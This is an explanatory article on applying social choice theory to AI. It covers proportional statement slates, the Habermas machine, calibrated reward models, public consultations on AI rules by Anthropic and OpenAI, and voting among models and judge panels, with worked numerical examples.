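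### Word limits and imperfect predictions

In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) limit the total number of words instead of the number of statements. Each person controls an equal share of the words, and a group can claim a statement if its members' shares add up to at least the statement's length. If nine people support a policy and one opposes it, two statements of equal length would make opinion look evenly split. Under this version of the condition, the supporters' view gets nine tenths of the words.

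The guarantee also provably weakens gradually as the queries get worse. Suppose predicted ratings are never off by more than one point, and each generated statement has at least 80 percent of the supporters that the best one would have. A group must then be 1.25 times the usual size to have a claim, and even then the guarantee is only that someone in the group gets a statement no more than two points below the level they all gave the alternative. The guarantee for the abortion study would be weaker still, because its 0.93-point error was an average and this calculation uses the largest error.

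Boehmer and colleagues tested their program, PROSE, on three sets of medicine reviews, each from 80 patients, and on 41 people's comments about how to improve Bowling Green, Kentucky. The comments came from Polis, a website where people post statements and vote on each other's. The limit was 160 words for each set of reviews (two per patient) and 164 for the city comments (four per person). The researchers compared PROSE with other methods, including clustering people without the greedy procedure and asking GPT-4o directly for a proportional slate. The last two columns show how many of 100 sampled statements revealed a violation.

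| Texts | Average rating, PROSE | Average rating, best alternative | Violations, PROSE | Violations, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, even spread of opinions | 3.42 | 3.14 | 19 | 30 |
| Birth control, mostly extreme opinions | 3.87 | 3.28 | 14 | 23 |
| Obesity | 3.39 | 3.20 | 10 | 17 |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 | 3.06 | 5 | 13 |

PROSE comes first throughout, though its lead in average rating on obesity could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o, rather than patients or residents, rated these slates from 1 to 6, using a different method from the one PROSE uses to build them. Boehmer and colleagues report that the two methods' ratings correlate only weakly. The weak correlation makes the test more independent, but it also means that at least one method is a poor guide to what people think.

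### The Habermas machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that looks for one statement a whole group can endorse. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, named it the Habermas machine after Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

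1. About five people each write a short opinion in private.
2. A language model writes many candidate group statements, and a second model predicts how each person would rank them.
3. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the statements that the group will see.
4. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same rule picks the winner.
5. They write criticisms of the winner, and the system uses these to produce revised statements, which they rank again.

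The rule is the Schulze method, which compares alternatives through chains of head-to-head victories. A chain's strength is the number of votes for the winner in its weakest victory. In the election with four ABC, three BCA and two CAB voters, A beats B with 6 votes, B beats C with 7 and C beats A with 5. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 6, which is more than C's 5 votes against A, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, because A has 6 votes against B and the chain from B through C to A has a strength of only 5. A therefore wins. The method is easy to compute, elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and prevents clones, which language models often produce, from splitting the vote.

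Tessler and colleagues ran experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. In one, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those written by a group member who had some training as a mediator and could earn a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. According to the article's summary, outside judges also rated the machine's statements higher for fairness, but in the detailed results there was no significant difference on whether a statement was a fair summary or included the minority's view.

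In the three main experiments, with 1,692 people, participants preferred the statement revised using their criticisms to the first one 64 to 68 percent of the time. In a further experiment, groups ranked revisions that used their criticisms above statements written without them, so people did not prefer the revisions just because these came last.

People's opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the minority's share of a group from the majority's, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The average score rose by about eight points during the discussions, but did not change among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions. In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, but views on Brexit did not shift.

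The results for minorities were mixed. The researchers used text embeddings to place opinions and group statements on a line from disagreement to agreement. The minority made up 29 percent of a divided group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. But the majority gained members in 29 to 32 percent of discussions, and the minority in 20 to 26 percent. These are averages, and the method does not guarantee any particular minority a place, as justified representation would. The machine also does not check facts, so a group can converge on a mistake.

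These experiments are much larger than the tests of generative social choice. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* notes that relatively little empirical work of this kind has been done.

### Several reward models for a divided population

A developer who fits one reward model to conflicting comparisons gets something like a Borda count. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a small set of reward models instead, with weights that add up to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two answers, the total weight of the models that prefer the first equals the share of people who prefer it. The calibration error is the average squared difference between that weight and that share.

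In the earlier example, three people rank ABC and two rank BCA. Two reward models, one ranking ABC with weight 0.6 and the other ranking BCA with weight 0.4, reproduce the split on every pair exactly. The best single ranking, ABC, has an error of 0.11. The Bradley–Terry model fitted to this example has an error of only 0.03 because it predicts percentages, but no single set of rewards can reduce the error to zero.

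The developer then trains one policy for each reward model. A chatbot can show users an answer from every policy, let them choose a policy, or pick one at random in proportion to the weights. If each policy always gave the answer its reward model scores highest, the random method would be the same as random dictatorship, and in the example it would give A about 60 percent of the time and B about 40 percent.

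A small set of reward models can come close to calibration. If a developer could draw 25 people at random and build a perfect reward model for each, the expected squared error on any comparison would be at most 1/(4 × 25), or 0.01, as in an opinion poll. That is a typical gap of at most 10 percentage points. The bound does not depend on the size of the population or the number of answers. However, Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for one prompt when the developer knows the exact split on every pair. Their practical method trains models one at a time, each on the errors left by the earlier ones.

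Halpern and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, three with human annotators and one with simulated preferences. Sets of two to four reward models had a lower error on new prompts than any single model could achieve by always siding with the majority, and improvement slowed after about six models. This is a weak baseline, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model also predicts percentages and can beat it, as in the example. The researchers also had each reward model choose among 100 existing answers to a prompt, and found that the models ranked these differently, but they did not train a chatbot on each model.

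Models can be perfectly calibrated on pairs and still misrepresent people's favourites. Suppose half the population ranks three answers BCA and the other half ranks them ACB. Every comparison is a tie, so two equally weighted models that rank ABC and CBA are perfectly calibrated. One of the resulting policies would favour C, which is nobody's favourite, and neither would favour B, which is the favourite of half the population. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that this problem cannot be solved with pairwise data.

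They also worry that a calibrated set could include extreme views. They prove that developers can remove models that disagree with people far more often than the best possible model does. For instance, if developers start with a perfectly calibrated set and remove every model that disagrees more than 11 times as often as the best one, the error rises to at most 0.01. But on three of their datasets, about a quarter or more of annotators disagree with the majority on an average pair, so no model can disagree even five times as often as the best one. The guarantee is therefore of little use for divided populations, where the problem matters most.

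### When a group needs one answer

A country needs one abortion law, and a slate of five popular statements does not determine what that law should be. A developer who consults the public before adopting a rule faces the same problem. Proportional answers are also a bad idea for questions of fact. If 30 percent of people hold a false belief, a chatbot should not repeat it in 30 percent of its answers. Halpern and colleagues suggest that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on very sensitive topics.

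If a group does need a single compromise, there is some evidence about what people consider fair. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people to choose between proposals that would benefit three equal groups by different amounts. In one case, the first proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, while the second would cut it by $51 for everyone. The first has the larger total benefit, but the second has the larger product of the benefits, or Nash welfare. When the two criteria favoured different proposals, participants strongly preferred the one with the larger product. However, the cases were imaginary and gave exact benefits, which ballots rarely provide.

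The methods that produce several answers have a different weakness. They often rely on a language model to judge what people would approve. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested such judgements. The study collected 3,000 opinions on ten public questions and had five language models write 750 summaries of them. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinions and rated the summaries for how well they represented those opinions, among other qualities. When language models predicted these ratings, the correlation with the real ones never exceeded 0.4.

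This is a serious problem for PROSE's results, which depend entirely on GPT-4o's ratings. It is less of a problem for the abortion study, where GPT-4o had long answers and several ratings from each person, and real people judged the final slate.

The researchers also trained a small model to predict people's ratings, which raised the average correlation to about 0.48. They used it to assess summaries by 18 language models and found that the summaries consistently under-represented minority views. The order in which the opinions appeared also affected the summaries. Because a correlation of 0.48 leaves a lot of error in individual predictions, the results are better evidence of a general tendency to under-represent minority views than of how badly any one summary does so.

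Fish and colleagues propose a safeguard for important decisions. After the language model produces a slate, participants would vote on its statements and on statements written by other participants. The organisers would adopt the slate only if no participant's statement revealed a violation of balanced justified representation. A large enough neglected group could therefore block the slate by writing one statement that all its members support, although the check would miss any violation that only an unwritten statement could reveal.

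## Public votes on how AI systems should behave

A chatbot's developer has to decide which questions are divisive enough to get several answers, what the chatbot should refuse and how it should behave by default. Developers have mostly made these decisions themselves, but since 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI have also consulted the public, in exercises with about a thousand participants each.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should treat these decisions as problems of social choice. Their argument has roughly four steps:

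1. People disagree about how an AI system should behave.
2. The system often has to behave in one way for everyone.
3. Any method of settling on that behaviour combines people's views somehow.
4. Developers should therefore choose the method openly and study its properties, instead of leaving it to the details of training.

They expect this to make systems fairer and more widely accepted. They also expect it to improve answers to factual questions, because a diverse group is less likely to overlook something.

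### How much people disagree

One objection to the first step is that the public exercises found more agreement than conflict. In Anthropic's exercise, described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the median statement had a gap of 75 percentage points between the share of votes that agreed and the share that disagreed. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants agreed with the company's existing rules about 80 percent of the time.

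However, these averages depend on which questions are asked. OpenAI found that the gaps were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it. Serious disagreement may therefore affect only a minority of questions, but developers most need guidance on those questions.

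Some apparent disagreement is just error. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, gives the example of doctors whose prescribing changes over the day as they get tired. A system trained on their decisions would learn the effects of fatigue as if they were medical judgements. Conitzer and colleagues accept that such effects are common, but warn that correcting for them requires a theory of what people "truly" value. A developer could abuse such a theory to discard inconvenient feedback.

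### One system or many

Conitzer and colleagues consider having separate AI systems for people who disagree. Each country could have its own, or developers could collect everyone's feedback first, group people with similar views, and build one for each group. This doesn't always work, because a national government may want one system for all its citizens, and separate systems with different goals may conflict.

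Another difficulty is that people care about what AI systems tell others. Someone who doesn't want chatbots to explain how to build a bomb will not be satisfied if only their own chatbot refuses. The Stanford chapter calls these nosy preferences and illustrates the problem with a theorem that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. Two people, Prude and Lewd, consider who should read a controversial book. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it than have nobody read it.

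If each person controls whether they read the book, "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it", because Prude prefers not to read it. "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it", because Lewd prefers to read it. But both would rather Prude read the book than Lewd, so the group's preferences form a cycle. No choice respects both people's control over their own reading and their shared preference.

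Even if users can customise a chatbot, the group still has to decide collectively how far customisation may go.

### Annotators as an electorate

The third step is too broad. It holds for methods that use feedback from many people, such as RLHF, where the fitted rewards follow something like a Borda count. But a company that writes its rules without consulting anyone is not combining people's views, even if its rules affect millions of people.

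Annotators differ from an electorate because developers recruit them, often through crowdwork platforms such as Mechanical Turk, and ask them to judge answers by criteria such as helpfulness. Their choices may reflect those instructions more than their own views of how AI should behave, and nobody chose them to represent the public.

Conitzer and colleagues see this as a reason to think harder about whom to ask. They suggest selecting a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or letting people elect representatives or delegate their votes. They also ask whether every vote should count equally, since some evaluators have more experience than others. Giving experienced evaluators more weight makes sense for judging whether code works, but is much harder to justify for deciding how an AI system should discuss abortion.

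In their view, everyone a system affects would ideally have a say, with someone else speaking for small children and animals. For a widely used chatbot, that is most of the world. In practice, somebody has to decide who can vote before any vote takes place.

### Arrow's theorem and the case for an explicit rule

Abhilash Mishra argued in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) that the theorems of Arrow and Sen make it impossible to align a system with everyone's values through RLHF. Mishra's recommendations included openness about voting rules and systems designed for narrower groups of users. But Arrow's conditions are very demanding, and Conitzer and colleagues give the usual response, which is to weaken the independence condition. Because Arrow's theorem applies to any method that combines rankings, including one that a developer adopts without noticing, it is a reason to find out which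 condition a method violates.

Another objection, made by Tan Zhi-Xuan and others in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), is that preferences leave out much of what matters about people's values, including the reasons behind them. They argue that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its role, such as that of a general assistant, and that the people concerned should negotiate those standards. This is a good argument against ballots that record only which answer someone prefers, but a weaker one against social choice in general, because negotiations can fail and the group then needs some way to choose between the proposed standards.

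Training also differs from an election, as Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig pointed out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024). Voters in an election can see all the candidates, but a language model can give an unlimited number of answers to an unlimited number of prompts. Halpern and colleagues describe three ways in which training has to generalise: from judged answers to new ones, from the prompts in the data to new prompts, and from the annotators to all users. A voting rule's guarantees apply to the answers that people voted on, so they may not hold for the trained model's behaviour.

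Conitzer and colleagues propose several ways to include an explicit rule despite these differences:

- A small jury ranks the same answers to each prompt, a voting rule combines the rankings, and developers train the reward model on the result.
- A model learns to predict how different kinds of people would rate any answer. Developers then combine its predictions for a representative sample of the population and use the result as the reward.
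- The system holds a simulated vote of this kind on several candidate answers each time a user asks a question.

The first option uses ten jurors per prompt, which costs ten times as much as one annotator. The other two make better use of each person's feedback, and developers can correct for an unrepresentative group of annotators. However, their votes are a model's guesses about what people think, and tests of such guesses on opinion summaries were not encouraging.

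### Cars, food and kidneys

Researchers had tried similar methods on narrower decisions before chatbots became popular. In 2018 Ritesh Noothigattu and others built a voting system for self-driving cars from answers to the Moral Machine, a website where people choose whom a car should spare in an unavoidable accident. WeBuildAI, a 2019 project by Min Kyung Lee and others, helped a charity in Pittsburgh decide where to send donated food. In 2020 Rachel Freedman and others used public opinion to set priorities in kidney exchange, in which patients with incompatible donors swap them.

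| | Self-driving cars | Food donations | Kidney exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 1.3 million website visitors | Roughly twenty donors, volunteers, recipients and staff | Nearly 300 online workers |
| Ballot | Which of two groups to spare | Which of two organisations should get a donation | Which of two patients should get a kidney |
| Rule | Average everyone's fitted preferences, then vote | Borda count of fitted preferences | Bradley–Terry scores for types of patient |
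| Effect | Research prototype | Recommendations to a human dispatcher | Simulations |

All three projects fitted models to people's choices to decide cases that nobody had voted on. Researchers designed the ballots, but the projects found their voters in different ways. Visitors to the Moral Machine chose to take part, for example, so even 1.3 million of them may not resemble the people whom self-driving cars will put at risk.

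Michael Feffer, Hoda Heidari and Zachary Lipton showed in 2023 that averaging fitted preferences can also give minorities less than their share of influence. Suppose 80 percent of voters care only about how many people the car spares, and 20 percent care just as strongly but only about how young those people are. The averaged preferences then give the number of people four times as much weight as age. When the two groups disagree, the minority wins only if the difference in age is more than four times the difference in number, measured on the model's scales. If dilemmas are spread evenly over all combinations of the two differences, the minority wins about 16 percent of disputes. It would win 20 percent if a randomly drawn voter decided each one. The shortfall grows as the two groups' preferences become more opposed.

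WeBuildAI let participants influence the result and also decide how much each group's votes should count. They gave the charity's staff the most weight. The dispatcher could still choose a different organisation.

In the kidney project, participants compared patients who differed in age, drinking habits and general health. The algorithm used the resulting scores only to choose between sets of exchanges that allowed the same number of transplants, so public opinion could change who received a kidney without reducing the number of transplants.

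### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model compares answers using a set of written principles called a constitution. Anthropic's employees wrote the original one. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked roughly 1,000 American adults to help write another. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* says the method is attractive because the public can understand and influence written principles more easily than other parts of training.

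For Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a survey company recruited a sample that was representative by age, gender, income and region. The organisers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because participants in pilot studies had submitted off-topic statements. The paper lists this screening among many judgement calls.

Participants used Polis, the website that also supplied the Bowling Green comments used to test PROSE. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own after voting on at least 30. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants added more than a thousand others, but only 275 statements remained after moderation.

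The aggregation rule was group-aware consensus. Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by how they vote, and here it found two, one nearly twice as large as the other. A statement's score is the share of the first group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the second group that agrees. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723. The following example uses invented statements and puts 65 percent of people in group A.

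| Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Agreement overall | Score | Included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | yes |
| 95% | 70% | 86% | 0.67 | no |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.64 | no |

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule, but the process requires more agreement than that, since even 80 percent support in both groups is not enough for a statement to pass. But it protects only minorities that Polis identifies as a group. If 14 percent of each group strongly opposed a statement and everyone else agreed with it, the statement would score 0.74 and pass.

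### The organisers' choices

To keep the training comparable, the organisers based the cut-off on the length of Anthropic's own constitution. They counted 95 distinct ideas in it and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number, so a longer company document would have let in more of the public's ideas. The scores were also uncertain, because the 275 statements received an average of at most 139 votes each, which gives a margin of error of about 0.1 near the cut-off. The median score was 0.70, so many statements may have been close enough to the cut-off for a different sample to change whether they were included.

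The moderators also removed statements that they considered impossible to implement, such as one that AI should report illegal activity. That was reasonable for a chatbot that could only write replies. It would be harder to defend for a system that can send emails, because the public might want a say in whether such a system should report illegal activity.

Two of the rejected statements contradicted each other. One put the common good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support across both groups to enter the public constitution. A consensus rule of this kind can identify what people agree on, but it does not resolve their disagreements. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they added principles independently and left the model to settle conflicts between them.

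### What the public constitution changed

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, one public and the other the company's own. About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in the company's. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and raters found them about equally helpful. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists believe the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. It seems to have declined to answer political opinion questions more often, which made its answers slightly less like those of every political group.

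These results show that a public constitution can be used without harming performance, but they don't show that the model followed it. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) reports that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow particular principles. Anthropic also concedes that it was probably a mistake to use the same training prompts for both models, because some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts.

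The vote did not bind Anthropic, which used the public constitution only for a research model. However, Anthropic reported in its model card for Claude 3 (2024) that it had added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

### OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec

The Model Spec, OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution, describes how the company's models should behave. For the 2025 exercise, OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants, who had to be able to read English, ranked four answers to each of at least five prompts, rather than voting on principles, and explained their choices. OpenAI selected the prompts, and language models wrote the answers, most of which were designed to reflect different opinions about how to respond.

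OpenAI then gave the Model Spec to a reasoning model and had it rank the same answers. The 80 percent agreement figure comes from comparing its rankings with the participants'. OpenAI notes that the model had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that earlier training rather than from the Model Spec.

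Where the rankings differed most, OpenAI looked for changes to the Model Spec that would bring it closer to participants' views. In one approach, a reasoning model proposed changes and tested whether they increased agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked these against participants' explanations. The researcher noticed some things the automated approach missed, such as the value participants would place on recognising indirect signs of suicidal intent. Nobody asked participants whether they supported the final proposals.

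OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which changes to accept. No level of support obliged them to accept a change, so there was no voting rule in the usual sense. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Participants supported allowing more political content tailored to particular people and allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI declined the first change and postponed a decision on the second.

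The refusal on political content can be defended, because participants ranked answers to one prompt at a time, while the danger of tailored propaganda lies in the combined effect of answers to millions of prompts. OpenAI gave this as an example of a risk that it could not detect from its data. But only the cases in which the public and the company disagree can show how much influence the public has. If a company accepts public views only when its own reviewers agree, it is consulting the public and should not describe the process as a vote.

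### Criteria written by the public

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used more of the same participants' data to find out why participants preferred some answers to others. For each prompt, participants had rated six criteria from −10 (the answer should avoid this) to 10 (the answer should do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria, which other participants did not see.

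An answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible total. Each criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 5, its weight is 5 × 2 = 10, the same as a criterion that one person writes and rates 10. One enthusiast can therefore have as much influence as 16 people with moderate views. Anyone who knew the rule would also have a reason to rate every criterion −10 or 10.

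The criteria often conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context. A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria per prompt, and it leaves out both of these requests. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects participants' dominant views.

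The researchers tested the scores on 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. Each person ranked three answers to each of up to 20 prompts. People preferred the answer with the higher score a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The scores were better at predicting the group's ranking, putting about 75 percent of pairs in the right order. The researchers obtained the group's ranking by averaging each answer's position, as the Borda rule does.

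The results did not bind OpenAI either. Hitzig and colleagues present the scores as a way to diagnose differences between models, and stress that a higher score is not always better because participants' criteria may conflict with principles such as safety.

### Giving a vote some force

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. None of the exercises so far gives the public that much control. The developers decided whom to ask and what to do with the results, and they or their partners decided which statements or answers people could vote on.

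In Community Notes, which adds users' corrections to posts on the social network X, the developer lets a fixed rule decide which notes appear. The Stanford chapter explains that the system fits a model to users' ratings of each note. One part of the model measures how far a rating reflects political agreement between the user and the note, and another measures how helpful the note seems after accounting for that agreement. A note appears if its helpfulness exceeds a set threshold, so support from the larger political camp alone is not enough.

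An AI developer would have good reasons not to let a thousand people decide all its rules, particularly if they had considered each prompt in isolation. But it could follow the kidney project and first identify several policies that it considers equally safe. It could then publish the options and the voting rule, and commit in advance to adopting the winner. The developer would still choose the options, but it could not discard the result because it disliked it.

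## AI models as voters and as candidates

In the public exercises, people voted on how AI models should behave. Models can also vote, as when a developer asks several of them the same question and keeps the most common answer. On leaderboards, models are the candidates, ranked by users' votes or test scores.

### Votes as evidence

A vote on where to eat expresses a preference, while a vote on whether a scan shows a tumour is evidence about a matter of fact. The two kinds of vote can require different voting rules.

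Suppose one adviser is right 90 percent of the time, four others are right 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The first says there is a tumour and the other four say there isn't. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the first adviser's vote gives odds of 9 to 1 for a tumour. Each of the other votes gives odds of 1.5 to 1 against, or about 5 to 1 for all four together. A tumour is still more likely, so the best rule is to follow the first adviser every time. That rule is right 90 percent of the time, while a majority vote of all five is right 79 percent of the time. In Arrow's terms the rule is a dictatorship, which would be a terrible way to combine five people's preferences.

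With more than two alternatives, the best rule depends on how voters make mistakes. If there is a true ranking, and each voter orders each pair correctly with the same probability above one half, the Kemeny ranking best explains the ballots because it agrees with the most pairwise votes. This justification for the Kemeny rule does not depend on anyone's welfare.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

In 1785, Condorcet published the best-known result about votes as evidence. It applies when an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and each person is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. As more people vote, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100 percent if p is above one half and falls toward zero if p is below one half.

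With three voters who are each right 70 percent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two are right with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. Five voters reach 83.7 percent and 25 reach about 98 percent.

Shared errors can remove this gain. In the table, every voter is right on 70 percent of questions overall. In the third column, voters are right 90 percent of the time on the three quarters of questions that are easy, and 10 percent of the time on the rest, which are misleading. In the last column, every voter always gets the same half of the questions right and has a 40 percent chance of being right on each of the others.

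| Voters | Independent errors | Some misleading questions | Half certain, half slightly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 73.6% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 74.6% | 65.9% |
| Very many | 100% | 75% | 50% |

A large group gets a question right only if its members are more likely to be right than wrong on that question. Average accuracy doesn't guarantee this. In the last column, each extra pair of voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

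### Many samples from one model

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a developer can ask it the same question many times and take a vote among the answers. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) reports that this method, called self-consistency, raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points in 2023. It also reports that the gain shrank in later work as the model's single answers improved.

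*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains why voting over a model's samples succeeds on some questions and fails on others. As the number of samples grows, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. In mathematics, correct derivations all reach the same number, while wrong answers tend to scatter. The correct answer can therefore win even if the model gives it only 40 percent of the time, as long as no single wrong answer is more common. A multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, and one tempting option can attract most of the errors. If that option is more common than the correct answer, taking more samples makes it more likely to win.

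### Panels of different models

Developers often use panels of models from different companies to judge other models' answers, hoping that the judges will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far the judges' mistakes differ, using nine models from seven families and four tests of 1,000 items each. In three tests, the models classified pairs of sentences, for example by whether the second follows from the first, and the correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had given. In the fourth, RewardBench, the models chose the better of two chatbot answers, and the correct choice was fixed.

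If n voters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the share of correct votes varies as much as it would with n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent voters. On the first test ρ was 0.391, so by this measure the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent voters. Adding more judges with the same average correlation cannot raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

| Test | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
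|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Using different companies' models helped little. Each of the three most correlated pairs of judges on MNLI combined models from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation. Kohli also tried two other voting rules. One weighted judges by their accuracy, and the other was a standard method that estimates each judge's typical errors from the votes alone. Neither closed more than 11 percent of the gap between the panel's performance and the performance predicted for independent judges.

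Panels can still be useful. The judges' average accuracy on MNLI was 67.5 percent, so the panel did 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random. To do as well with one judge, a developer has to find out which is best, and that takes questions with known answers. The sentence tests also may not have correct answers where the 100 annotators were split, but the result on RewardBench, which doesn't have this problem, was no better.

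The number of effective votes is also an imperfect guide to how much a panel gains. In the earlier table, voting helps in the third column, where errors have a correlation of 0.57, but does harm in the last, where the correlation is only 0.43. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the accuracy of a very large panel under a different model of shared errors, in which each judge's success depends on a mixture of a common factor and individual luck. If each judge is right 70 percent of the time and the two parts matter equally, accuracy approaches about 77 percent as the panel grows.

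*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence from many more models. It compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices. Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since examiners write tempting wrong options on purpose. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after controlling for models from the same company. Using better models may therefore make each judge on a panel more reliable without making the judges' errors more independent.

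*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger agreement. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but no one could have identified which one from the votes.

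Shared errors also bias the marks that models give each other. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a weaker model gets 60 of those 80 right and the other 40 questions wrong. If both give the same wrong answer to 12 of the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, the judge gives the weaker model 72 marks instead of 60. A model that is better than the judge loses marks when it correctly answers questions the judge gets wrong. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real models, and marks were especially inflated for models from the judge's own company.

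*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes checking whether the models' reasoning is valid instead of only counting their answers. This could allow a correct answer to be chosen even when only a minority of models give it, though an auditor that is itself a language model may make the same mistake as the majority.

### What a split vote tells the user

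People who consult several AI models see the individual answers as well as the majority. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out that under the theorem's assumptions, adding advisers makes the majority more reliable but disagreement more common. They count a panel as visibly split if at least two advisers are on each side. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is almost certainly right, but the panel is split 61 percent of the time.

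The probability of a correct majority and the probability of a split vote both approach 1 as the panel grows, and the advisers' accuracy, p, determines which approaches 1 faster. For K advisers, the chance that the majority is wrong shrinks roughly like (2√(p(1 − p)))^K, and the chance of a near-unanimous vote shrinks roughly like p^K. These rates are equal when p is 0.8. When p is higher, a correct majority is always more likely than a split. When p is lower, a split eventually becomes more likely, starting at 14 advisers for p = 0.7 and six for p = 0.6.

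A split vote therefore doesn't mean that voting has failed, but the majority's reliability depends on its margin. If 14 advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time divide 8 to 6, the majority is right with probability 0.845. Two such advisers who agree would be right with the same probability, because under these assumptions each vote on one side cancels a vote on the other.

Sasahara and colleagues present theory and simulations, with no experiments on users or real models. In Kohli's data, assuming that judges err independently makes a unanimous panel look far more reliable than it is. When all nine judges agreed on MNLI, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges.

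### Chatbot Arena

In April 2023, academic researchers launched Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by public vote. A user types any prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. These votes are partly evidence of which answer is correct and partly expressions of preference. A user who asks for a poem wants one they like, but a proof has to be correct, and the user may not be able to check it.

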